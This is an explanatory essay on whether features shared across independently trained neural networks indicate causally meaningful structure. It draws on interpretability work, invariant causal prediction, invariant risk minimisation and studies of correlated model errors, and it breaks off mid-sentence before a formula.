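# Agreement across independently trained models as a test for causally meaningful features

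## What does it mean to say that a feature shared by many models is causally meaningful?

Neural networks trained separately, from different starting points or with different designs and data, often develop similar internal parts. For example, vision models with very different architectures contain units that respond to curved edges, even though nobody built those units in. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, hope that a feature found in many independently trained models probably reflects something in the world and not an accident of one training run. The idea resembles replication in science, and also a principle from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, which holds that relationships that stay the same as conditions change are the best candidates for causal ones. How far this hope is justified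 depends on what "causally meaningful" means. The phrase can refer to at least three different claims, and agreement between models is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

### Features and the tools that find them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A layer of 4,096 neurons therefore represents a photograph as 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents somewhere in that space. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means that it assigns each input a single number. Sometimes that number is the activation of one neuron. More often it is a weighted sum of many activations,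 which is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The weights define a direction in the space.

Single neurons would be a more convenient unit, but many respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

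If features lie along directions that no single neuron marks, someone has to find the directions. The standard tool since about 2023 is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction, one dictionary entry, and fᵢ is how strongly that entry is present in this particular input. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. The penalty matters because the dictionary has more entries than x has dimensions, so the sum can be written in infinitely many ways. Sparsity is supposed to select the meaningful one, but it does not always select the same one. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data with a different random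 seed often reproduces fewer than half of the entries, and that the frequent and semantically clear ones are the most likely to recur.

The networks can also differ in many ways. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what determines a trained network: the architecture, the data, the objective (the task it is scored on), and the learning rule together with the initial weights. One complete setting of these is a training configuration. The smallest change to it is a new random seed, which alters the initial weights and usually the order of the examples. The largest changes replace the objective or the modality (the kind of data), for example by training one model only on images and the other only on text. "Independently trained" can therefore describe two runs of the same program or two systems with hardly anything in common, and a feature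 shared by the second pair has passed a much harder test.

### Three claims in one phrase

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures were taken in green pastures and most of the camel pictures in deserts. The network can do very well in training by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows a similar failure in practice. A recognition system labels a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top labels include water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another cow on a beach, its most specific label for the animal is "mammal".

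Suppose someone looks inside such a classifier and finds a direction whose value rises with the amount of grass in the picture. Is this feature causally meaningful?

A grass feature in an image classifier is causally meaningful in one sense, because it tracks a variable in the world. If the photographer moves from grass to a patch of sand, the feature's value drops. The model also uses the feature. Lowering its value inside the network, without changing the picture, lowers the score for "cow". But grass is not a cause of the target, the thing the model is supposed to predict. Changing the ground under an animal doesn't change whether it is a cow.

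Other combinations of true and false claims are possible. The same classifier might contain a direction that tracks the shape of the animal's body, which does bear on whether it is a cow, but if the later layers rely only on grass, changing the shape feature would not change the output. Interpretability researchers often encounter this case because a popular way to find features is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful probe establishes an association but does not show what an intervention would do. Conversely, the network's output can depend on a neuron that corresponds to no single variable in the world, like the one for cat faces and car fronts. Whether a variable is a cause of the target does not depend on the network,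 since anatomy would distinguish cows from camels even if nobody had ever trained a classifier.

Each claim needs its own experiment. To check tracking, researchers vary the world, or at least the input, and watch the feature. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors by rendering artificial curves at many orientations and curvatures. The units fired near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. To check use, researchers change the feature inside the network and watch the output. To check that a variable causes the target, they have to change the variable itself and see what happens to the target, because experiments on the network's internals can't replace that test.

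Whether a feature counts as a cause can depend on how the target is defined, which the cow example tends to hide. The animal's shape in the photograph is an effect of the target if the target is the kind of animal present, but it is one of the causes if the target is the label a human annotator typed after looking at the photograph. Arjovsky and colleagues present this disagreement as a dialogue between two fictional students. One holds that images of handwritten digits are effects of what the writer had in mind, and the other that most labelled datasets record a judgement that the pixels caused. Grass is not a cause under either definition (assuming attentive annotators), but for many other features the answer depends on the target, which papers in this area seldom specify.

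Definitions in the literature tend to require both that a feature tracks a concept and that the model uses it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) defines an interpretable SAE feature as one that reliably activates when a human concept is in the input and that changes the same concept in the output when manipulated. The grass feature meets this sensible standard. A shortcut, a cue that predicts the target in the training data but fails when conditions change, can be both real and interpretable.

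### Where artefacts come from

A feature is an artefact, rather than one that tracks something in the world, if it exists because of how someone built, trained or examined the model. The most obvious source of artefacts is the random seed, which influences which of many roughly equally good solutions a training run reaches. Some features may exist only in that solution.

Architecture also affects the features a network learns. AlexNet had limited connections between some layers because its designers had to split it across two graphics processors. When Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared networks of this type in *Convergent Learning*, they first removed the split so that they wouldn't mistake a grouping imposed by the hardware for one that had arisen naturally. The training objective has a subtler influence. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, requires a classifier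 to separate over a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 devotes a large number of neurons to dogs. Those neurons respond to something real, but their share of the network reflects ImageNet's labels rather than the place of dogs among animals.

Data selection can also distort what a network learns. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, nothing in training requires the network to represent the two separately, and it may form a single cow-on-grass feature. That feature is an artefact, even though cows and grass are both real. Alternatively, the network may learn a real feature, such as grass, but associate it with the wrong target, such as the label "cow".

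People forget that the measuring tool can change which features appear, even when the network under study stays the same. An SAE may contain an entry that seems to stand for "starts with S" but doesn't activate on the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Enlarging the dictionary may also split one entry for "bank" into several. Barez and colleagues count both among the known failure modes of SAEs.

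Sorting artefacts by source is useful because varying one source can expose only the artefacts it causes. If a network is retrained from a new seed on the same pasture photographs, grass will be just as predictive as before, so the new network may rely on it too.

### The proposal

If researchers had a list of the true variables, they could compare each feature with it. They have such a list for artificial data but not for a language model trained on much of the internet, and Joshi and colleagues treat the lack of true concept labels as a basic condition of the field. The available substitutes are weak or laborious. In a common automatic check, a language model writes a description of a feature, which is then scored on how well it predicts when the feature activates on new text, but these scores can be high even for random structure. The work on curve detectors was far more convincing, but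 it used seven separate lines of argument for one family of units, and a large SAE dictionary can hold millions of entries. Recurrence is attractive because a computer can measure it for all of them without labels or any judgment about what a feature means.

The proposal is to take a feature found in one model and search for it in other models trained under different configurations. Recurrence counts as evidence that the feature tracks something real, and failure to recur counts as evidence that it is an artefact.

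A little probability makes the conditions explicit. Let R be the event that the feature recurs. Then finding R multiplies the odds of "real" against "artefact" by

P(R | real) / P(R | artefact)

and not finding it multiplies the odds by P(not R | real) / P(not R | artefact). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of real features recur and 10% of artefacts do. Recurrence then multiplies the odds by nine and absence divides them by nine, which would make an excellent test. Now suppose that the models are small, or see different slices of the world, so that only 30% of real features recur, against 3% of artefacts. Recurrence is still worth a factor of ten, but absence multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.97, about 0.72, and hardly moves them. The two halves of the proposal can therefore differ greatly in strength, and someone may accept the positive half while rejecting the negative one. Suppose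 finally that all the models share the source of the artefact, so that 80% of artefacts recur along with 90% of real features. Then agreement is worth almost nothing, however many models agree.

Li and colleagues introduced the term "convergent learning" in 2015. They trained four networks that differed only in their random initial weights and reached nearly the same accuracy, then matched units between networks by how strongly their activations correlated. Many units had a near-perfect counterpart, but others had no close match. In a comparison of two of the networks, 17% of the units in the first layer and 92% in the fourth had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. Some of these units may carry information that the other network spreads over several units. Li and colleagues also asked whether units that respond to both wheels and faces recur because they are helpful or are just noisy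 products of imperfect training, a question that is central to the present proposal.

Five years later, Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims. The third, universality, was that analogous features form across models and tasks. They had seen curve detectors in four families of vision model, and some low-level features both in networks trained on ImageNet and in networks trained on photographs of places. They called this evidence anecdotal and gave a warning that applies to nearly every later measurement. A detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will correlate strongly on ordinary photographs, although they are different features. Features in two models may therefore correlate highly even though they detect different things.

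*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) turned the observation into a search strategy: "look for that which is universal". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the most ambitious version of the claim, proposing that images and text are two projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of it. The paper supported this with measurements across many models and a mathematical argument. But a good statistical model of reality includes correlations, such as the fact that cows are usually found on grass.

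Published claims about shared features vary in strength. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an SAE feature which keeps emerging across training runs is more likely a "stable abstraction learned from the data distribution" than an artefact of one run. Such an abstraction reflects a pattern in the data, which may or may not correspond to a variable in the world. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 vision models and finds that many dimensions recur across them, and that model-specific dimensions are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues judge the evidence that internal representations converge on one canonical form to be weaker than the evidence for recurring computational patterns. Testing features by agreement does not require full convergence. If every feature recurred in every model, including artefacts,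 recurrence could not be used to distinguish artefacts from meaningful features.

Of the three claims, recurrence is meant to support tracking. Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that disabling neurons shared across five language models significantly worsens their predictions. This is good evidence that the models use those neurons, but it comes from disabling them, not from finding them in several models. Recurrence also doesn't show that a feature is a cause of the target. A hundred classifiers trained on pasture photographs could all contain the grass feature without making grass any more relevant to being a cow. The idea that agreement might still identify causes of the target is appealing because, in causal inference, stability under changed conditions can do so under certain assumptions.

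## What does the invariance principle in causal inference say?

The cow photographs suggest a way to tell a shortcut from a cause without knowing in advance which is which. In pictures from enough different places, the link between grass and cows will weaken somewhere, while the link between a cow's anatomy and its being a cow will hold everywhere. Causal inference makes this idea precise with a statistical test and a proof of what the test guarantees. The test compares datasets, not trained models, so its assumptions matter to anyone who wants to apply the idea to models.

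### Structural equations and environments

A structural equation describes how one variable gets its value. Take three quantities, each measured as a deviation from its average: the water X₁ that a field receives, its harvest Y, and the grain X₂ that reaches the mill. Suppose that

Y = X₁ + ε
X₂ = Y + η

where ε and η are noise terms that stand for everything else that affects the harvest and the deliveries. They are independent of each other and of the water. These equations run in one direction only. Watering the field more would raise the harvest, and then the deliveries. Buying extra grain for the mill would raise X₂ and do nothing for the harvest, even though deliveries predict the harvest well. The variables on the right-hand side of Y's equation, here only X₁, are its direct causes. An intervention changes one equation and leaves the others as they were.

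An environment is one setting in which people collect data, such as a region, a hospital or an experimental condition. Regions may differ in how much the water supply varies or in how reliable the carts are. But if the equation for Y is the same in all of them, so is the distribution of Y given its direct causes. This is because once the direct causes have fixed values, only ε can still vary, and its distribution doesn't depend on the environment.

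In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Much later, researchers tried to use it in reverse, by looking for whatever stays the same in order to find causes.

### Invariant causal prediction

The method comes from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It needs a target Y, a list of candidate predictors X₁, …, Xₚ, and data labelled by environment. Nobody has to know which variables changed between environments. For every subset S of the candidates, the method tests the hypothesis

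H(S): the distribution of Y given the variables in S is the same in every environment.

In the linear version, this means that one set of coefficients and one error distribution fit all the environments, with the error independent of the variables in S. For the empty set, which also counts as a subset, the hypothesis is that Y has the same distribution in every environment. The output, Ŝ, is the intersection of all the sets that the test fails to reject, meaning the variables that all of those sets contain.

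Let S* be the true set of direct causes, and suppose that each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. Then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the output contains no false cause. This is because H(S*) is true, so the test keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the intersection can't contain anything outside S*, however many mistakes the other tests make. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the method finds any causes, since a method that always returned the empty set would also satisfy it.

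Peters and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from 100 kinds of random linear system, with 1,000 data sets for each. Its rate of false selections never exceeded 5%, while the error rate of every competing method reached 40% or more. But it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

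### The harvest example in numbers

Suppose there are two regions, and ε has variance 1 in both. In region 1, the water and the delivery noise η each have variance 1. In region 2, the water has variance 2 and η has variance 4.

The slope of a regression of Y on X₂ is their covariance divided by the variance of X₂. Since X₂ is Y plus independent noise, the covariance equals the variance of Y. In region 1, the slope is 2/3. In region 2, Y has variance 3 and X₂ has variance 7, so the slope is 3/7. The slope is lower in region 2 because the unreliable carts make deliveries a less accurate measure of the harvest.

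A regression with both predictors can use X₂ − X₁, which equals ε + η, to estimate ε. The best estimate multiplies this difference by 1/(1 + Var η), so the weight on X₂ is 1/2 in region 1 and 1/5 in region 2. The weight on X₁ is 1 minus the weight on X₂.

| Set S | Weights in region 1 | Weights in region 2 | Error variance in regions 1 and 2 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 2 and 3 | No |
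| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| {X₂} | 2/3 | 3/7 | 2/3 and 12/7 | No |
| {X₁, X₂} | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5 | 1/2 and 4/5 | No |

Only {X₁} passes, and the method correctly names water as the cause. (This assumes enough data for the test to detect every real difference.)

Suppose instead that the regions differ only in their water, whose variance is again 1 and then 2, while η has variance 1 in both. The empty set fails as before, and {X₂} fails too because the slope on X₂ alone goes from 2/3 to 3/4. Both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, the latter with weights of 1/2 and 1/2 and an error variance of 1/2 in both regions. Deliveries, which are an effect of the harvest, therefore belong to an invariant set that predicts the harvest better than water alone. Picking the most accurate invariant set would wrongly list deliveries as a cause, but taking the intersection of {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} removes them.

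If nothing differs between the regions, all four sets pass. Their intersection is empty, so the method identifies no causes. This is the right answer, because two samples from the same distribution are no more informative about causes than one large sample.

### What the method assumes

The method can identify a cause of Y only if the environments differ in ways that disturb Y's causes. Suppose that the carts get worse in region 2 but the water supply is the same. Then {X₁} passes, but the empty set also passes because the harvest has the same distribution in both regions, so the output is empty. Disturbing an effect of Y can only rule out that effect as a cause.

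Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, the method can identify every direct cause if each predictor has its own intervention in some environment. A single second environment that randomly rescales the noise in all the predictors at once is also enough, and this is roughly what happens in the table. These conditions are often stricter than necessary. For some causal structures, a single intervention on the right variable is enough. In principle, adding environments never hurts, because each one can only eliminate more sets of predictors.

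The equation for Y must also stay the same. If a blight in region 2 makes ε more variable, even {X₁} fails. Typically no set passes, and the original method then returns nothing by convention, which is a safe way to fail. In *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, Li and Goeman (2026) instead follow the mathematical rule that the intersection of no sets contains everything, so their version would return every candidate.

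Hidden common causes are harder to exclude. Suppose that the farmer's wealth H pays for both irrigation and fertiliser, so that X₁ = H + ν and Y = X₁ + H + ε, where H has variance 1 and is unrecorded. The slope of Y on X₁ is then 1 + 1/(1 + Var ν). If Var ν rises from 1 to 3, the slope falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so {X₁} fails the invariance test even though water's effect on Y has not changed. Even then, as Bühlmann explains, if no effects cancel exactly, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, with the same probability.

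Someone also has to decide what counts as an environment. It's fine to split a data set by year, since the harvest can't affect the date, but not by delivery size. Fields with large deliveries tend to be those where ε was high, so splitting by size would itself change the distribution of the harvest given the water.

### Why invariance does not imply causation

Under these assumptions, direct causes form an invariant set. Bühlmann stresses that the converse requires either very many environments or special assumptions about the equations or the noise. We have already seen one way it can fail, in the delivery example. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives another example, in which Y has two direct causes, X₁ and X₃, and X₃ depends on X₂. The environments disturb X₁ and X₂ but leave the link from X₂ to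 X₃ alone. Then {X₁, X₂} is just as invariant as {X₁, X₃}, because X₂ can stand in for X₃. Only X₁ is in the intersection, so the method misses X₃, a true cause. Someone who took the first invariant set they found might report X₂ as a direct cause.

I think of this as the main limit on the whole approach: a test can only compare the environments that someone has observed.

 If every region in the data had grass wherever it had cows, grass would pass too.

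### Caution and cost

The best-known application to real data uses yeast. The data cover the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The researchers treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the altered strains as the other, and held back some deletions to check the predictions. According to Bühlmann, the method found only eight significant effects among these thousands of genes, but six of them were real and strong. For comparison, Peters and colleagues put the success rate of random guessing at about 9% under their own criterion for a real effect.

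Part of the problem is that the entire output must be free of errors. Li and Goeman keep the same tests but draw weaker conclusions from them, such as a lower bound on the number of true causes in a group of variables. In one of their simulated data sets, eight of the ten candidates were causes. At 90% confidence, the original method identified three, and the new bound put the total at six or more without identifying which variables they were.

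Computation is another obstacle, because p candidates have 2ᵖ subsets. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first cut the list to ten candidates per gene and then tried only sets of up to three. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search over subsets by fitting one regression with all the candidates. It lets the weights vary between environments and accepts a predictor if its weight is clearly non-zero and hardly varies. This made it possible to consider 200 candidates per gene, but it gives up the protection that comes from intersecting the accepted sets. When only the water differs between regions, deliveries keep a weight of 1/2 in both, so this rule would accept them.

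Zhang and colleagues keep the intersection rule but speed up the search. For each variable, an optimisation program looks for the most invariant set that leaves it out. If even that set is clearly not invariant across environments, the variable must be a cause. The program can rule out whole groups of subsets without checking each one. Zhang and colleagues also found that the faster of the two original tests, which fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the errors across environments, can miss real differences. In their example, the slope on a non-causal variable is 1/5 in one environment and 4/5 in the other. The pooled slope is 1/2, and the errors around it have variance 2.25 in both environments, so the test detects no difference. It therefore wrongly accepts an extra set, which shrinks the intersection and makes the method miss a true cause.

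### Invariant risk minimisation

All these methods start from a list of meaningful variables. An image classifier starts from pixels, and no single pixel is a candidate cause of anything interesting. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, tries to learn the variables as well. It divides the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which reads them. Training then solves

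minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to: for every environment e, w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) given Φ

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. In words, the features must be such that the same classifier is the best one everywhere. If Φ passes on the amount of grass, the best classifier in a region of pastures will rely on it more than the best classifier in a region with many beaches, so no single w satisfies the constraint. Since the exact problem is hard to solve, the practical version adds a penalty: the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w, which is zero when w is at its best there.

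IRM selects the rule with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraint, rather than taking an intersection. In the harvest example where only the water changes, IRM with squared error would use both water and deliveries, because that rule is invariant and more accurate than using water alone. This is sensible for prediction, at least until the carts get worse, but it fails as a way to find causes.

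The guarantees are weak even for prediction. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with two groups of hidden features: invariant features, which have the same relationship to the label in every environment, and environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies. When the data are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the ideal predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the best solution under IRM generally relies on environmental features and has a lower loss than the ideal predictor.

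An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Let grass and blue sky be two environmental features with noise of variance 1, and let the label be +1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the first environment, the average grass score is 3 times the label and the average sky score is 1 times the label. In the second, these numbers are 1 and 3. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 4 times the label in both environments, with the same variance. The best classifier on the sum is therefore identical in the two environments, which satisfies the constraint. In a third environment where neither grass nor sky is related to cows, the sum is useless. If the training data had included that environment, the sum would have violated the constraint. But photographs have many environmental features, and data sets rarely include enough labelled environments to rule out every such combination.

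Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear result is bleaker. They construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one close to the training data and like an ordinarily trained one everywhere else. Only a tiny fraction of the training data falls in the second region, so behavior there barely affects the penalty. In a sufficiently different environment, almost every input falls there, and if the environmental correlations are reversed, the predictor is wrong nearly every time. This proves that such a predictor can satisfy the practical objective, not that training would find it. Still, the objective offers little assurance under the large shifts it was meant to handle, because it can't distinguish this predictor from the ideal one.

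### Do causal predictors travel better in practice?

If causal relationships are the stable ones, a model that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new domain. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with real data from several domains. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target, trained models on either these features alone or all available features, and tested the models both in the domain they were trained on and in another.

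Nastl and Hardt found that models trained on all the features were more accurate every time than models trained only on the causal features, in both the old domain and the new one. Accuracy fell at least as much between domains for the causal models. Methods designed for causal generalisation did no better than standard models trained on the causal features. The findings held after checks for features that might have been misclassified.

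The higher accuracy of the full models is consistent with the theory. Bühlmann shows for linear models that causal coefficients minimise the worst-case error over all environments that leave Y's equation unchanged, however extreme, so they can be less accurate than other coefficients in milder environments. In the harvest example, a rule trained in region 1 on both predictors has an error variance of (1 + Var η)/4 in a new region, while the causal rule, which uses water alone, always has an error variance of 1. The full rule is therefore more accurate only while the variance of the delivery noise is below 3, three times its value in training.

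The drop in accuracy is harder to explain. In the harvest example, the causal rule loses no accuracy in a new setting, while the full rule loses some as soon as the carts get worse. If real causal models lose as much as the others, the relationships between their features and the target must be changing too. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that several of the causal features in these data sets do have a relationship to the target that shifts between domains, while some non-causal features have a stable one. On this reading, Nastl and Hardt's results show that the assumptions of causal generalisation failed in these data, and are not a fair test of what happens when those assumptions hold.

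That defence keeps the theorem true but leaves it much less useful in practice. The theorem guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes, acting through an unchanged mechanism. A survey of income or health records only some of the causes, and those may not be stable by themselves.

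## Can differently trained models play the part of environments?

The proposal to test features by agreement replaces the causal method's environments with trained networks. Networks with different training configurations take the place of regions with different weather and carts, and a feature that researchers find in every network takes the place of a relationship that holds in every region. If this substitution were sound, a feature that persisted across enough changes of architecture, objective and data would be a good candidate for something causal. Most of the premises behind the substitution fail, though some of them can be repaired.

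### The analogy, premise by premise

In the causal method, environments differ in the distribution of their data. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) gives encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles as examples of natural environments in text. A training configuration includes an architecture, objective, optimiser, seed and data set, but only the data set can change that distribution. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that probability is relative to a single distribution, while invariance is a property across distributions. A hundred networks trained on the same photographs are therefore a hundred samples from one environment. Comparing them can show how reliably training extracts a pattern from those photographs, but not whether the pattern would hold in other environments.

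The two methods also test different things. Invariant causal prediction tests whether the relationship between the predictors and the target stays constant, while a search for shared features tests only whether a feature is present in each model. In the harvest example, clerks in both regions record deliveries to the mill, so the search would accept deliveries as readily as water. Invariant causal prediction rejects deliveries because their slope differs between the regions, but the search estimates no slope. Even training the networks in truly different environments doesn't solve this problem. A classifier trained on pastures and one trained on photographs where cows stand on grass no more often than camels do might both represent grass, although grass predicts the label only in the first classifier's training data.

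Researchers could add the missing step by testing whether the relationship between a trained network's feature and the target holds across several data sets. This would be a proper use of the invariance principle, but the data sets would be the environments and the network would only supply the variable.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a network in another way, as a reference model for splitting one data set into environments. Suppose the reference model relies entirely on grass. The most revealing split then puts cows on grass and camels on sand in one environment, and cows on sand and camels on grass in the other. Grass perfectly predicts "cow" in the first and "camel" in the second, so IRM strongly penalizes relying on it. Splitting by the label like this is safe only if grass is equally reliable for cows and camels. Otherwise the split itself changes how the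 animal's shape relates to the label. In the paper's experiments, IRM did better with inferred environments than with handmade ones. The reference model helps because it has learned the shortcut, so adding more networks that agreed on grass would not make it more useful.

*Invariant Rationalization* (2020), which looks for the parts of a text that justify a prediction, also requires that environments not change how the target responds to its causes. Training configurations easily meet this requirement because a new random seed or architecture changes nothing in the world the data came from. But this also means that they don't disturb the candidate variables, and the causal test gets its power from environments that do.

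Invariant causal prediction identifies fewer causes as the environments become more alike, and returns nothing when they don't differ. A test based on agreement across models fails more dangerously, because it certifies more features as the models become more alike. Models that don't differ share nearly all their features, so the test would certify nearly all of them.

Intermediate cases are difficult even for methods built around environments. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) simulates pairs of training environments that differ in one scale parameter, which is 0.2 in the first and 2, 1 or 0.6 in the second. It uses similar environments because spurious features can then misleadingly reduce the training loss. Two large collections of web text may be this kind of pair.

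### What two models have in common

A causal graph shows where agreement can come from. The world's causal structure and accidental correlations determine what there is to record. Photographers then choose scenes, annotators choose labels and engineers filter the results. Arrows run into each network from the selected data and from its own architecture, objective, optimiser and seed. Another arrow runs from the measuring tool to the features that researchers report.

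When this graph is drawn for two networks, any node with a path to both reports can explain why they agree. The world is always such a node, and the proposal relies on the world being the cause of the agreement. But data selection, architecture, objective and measuring tool are also common causes unless someone has varied them.

| What differs between the models | What recurrence then counts against | What could still explain the agreement |
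|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of the initial weights or the order of examples | The data, architecture, objective and measuring tool |
| Architecture | A grouping that one design imposes | The data, the objective and anything the designs share |
| Objective | A distinction that only one task rewards, such as dog breeds | The inputs, including cows that always stand on grass |
| Dataset | A quirk of one collection | Overlapping content, shared habits of selection and correlations present in both |
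| Modality | An effect of the medium, such as camera blur or spelling | People's choices about what to photograph and describe, and correlations in the world |

Each row assumes everything else stays fixed, and none of the five changes affects the measuring tool. Architecture alone can produce a lot of apparent agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models with random, untrained weights score higher than trained ones on a common measure of similarity between representations.

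Changing the dataset comes closest to creating a new environment, but it is hard to tell from a dataset's name how new it is. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts copies of sentences from the same six novels in two large training collections, OLMo-mix and the Pile. A typical sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo-mix and 10 times in the Pile, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile. Across 747 sentences, the rank correlation between the two counts was only 0.15. Models trained on these collections have therefore seen the same material at quite different frequencies. Comparing them could reveal a feature that depends on heavy repetition, but not one that depends on Melville's style.

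Changing the modality removes more shared causes, since a language model receives no pixels. But people tend to both photograph and write about cows in fields, so an image model and a language model may both associate cows with grass.

Wrong answers suggest that common causes are strong in practice. Two models may give the same right answer because it is true, but a shared wrong answer must have another explanation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

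Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. But even after Kim and colleagues accounted for such factors, pairs of more accurate models had more similar errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. No public information connected the two, so a researcher who wanted independent models could easily have chosen them.

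Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. Comparing models with people helps separate the two explanations. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people and language models each picked a fifth of the sentences in a document. Two human readers overlapped only 4 percentage points more than the position and length of the sentences would predict, compared with about 9 points for the median pair of models and about 20 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. There is no correct choice of sentences, so the models may have noticed something that readers miss, but we can't tell from their agreement whether they have.

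### What agreement is worth when models share a cause

An example with invented numbers shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose that before any comparison, a feature has a 0.3 probability of being real, meaning that it tracks a variable in the world. A real feature recurs in each further model with probability 0.8, and an artefact of the seed with probability 0.1, independently in each model. Three recurrences then multiply the odds by (0.8/0.1)³ = 512, from 3:7 to about 219:1, which raises the probability to 0.995.

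Now suppose that 30% of artefacts have a cause that all the models share, and that these artefacts also recur with probability 0.8. After n recurrences in n further models, the likelihood ratio is

0.8ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ).

As more models agree, the second term in the denominator soon becomes negligible, and the ratio approaches but never exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Recurrences | Probability that the feature is real, with seed artefacts only | The same, if 30% of artefacts have a shared cause |
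|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.587 |
| 10 | Above 0.999 | 0.588 |

Nearly all of the increase in the last column comes from the first two models. They eliminate most seed artefacts, leaving little for another model of the same kind to eliminate. The maximum probability depends on the share of artefacts with a common cause. If that share were 5% instead of 30%, the probability could reach 0.90, and at 1% it could reach 0.98.

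Agreement can even be evidence against a feature being real. Suppose the shared artefacts recur with probability 0.9, slightly more reliably than real features. This could easily happen if an architecture imposes them on every network while some networks are too small to learn every real feature. After three recurrences, the probability that the feature is real is 0.50, and after ten it has fallen to 0.31, almost back to its starting value.

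Studies of language models that judge other models' answers have found a similar ceiling. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of such judges is worth. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.206 were worth about 3.5 votes, even when they were unanimous. A standard formula for n votes with equal correlation ρ, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same figure. At this correlation, the formula's result stays below 1/0.206, or about 4.9, however many judges are added. A larger panel of 16 judges from five model families was worth about 4.7 votes.

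These results concern answers, and two models might reach the same answer through different internal features. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked inside 15 language models by training probes to judge from the activations whether a claim was true. They define false agreement as the event in which two readers, such as two probes, both accept the same false claim. If the readers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, its probability is

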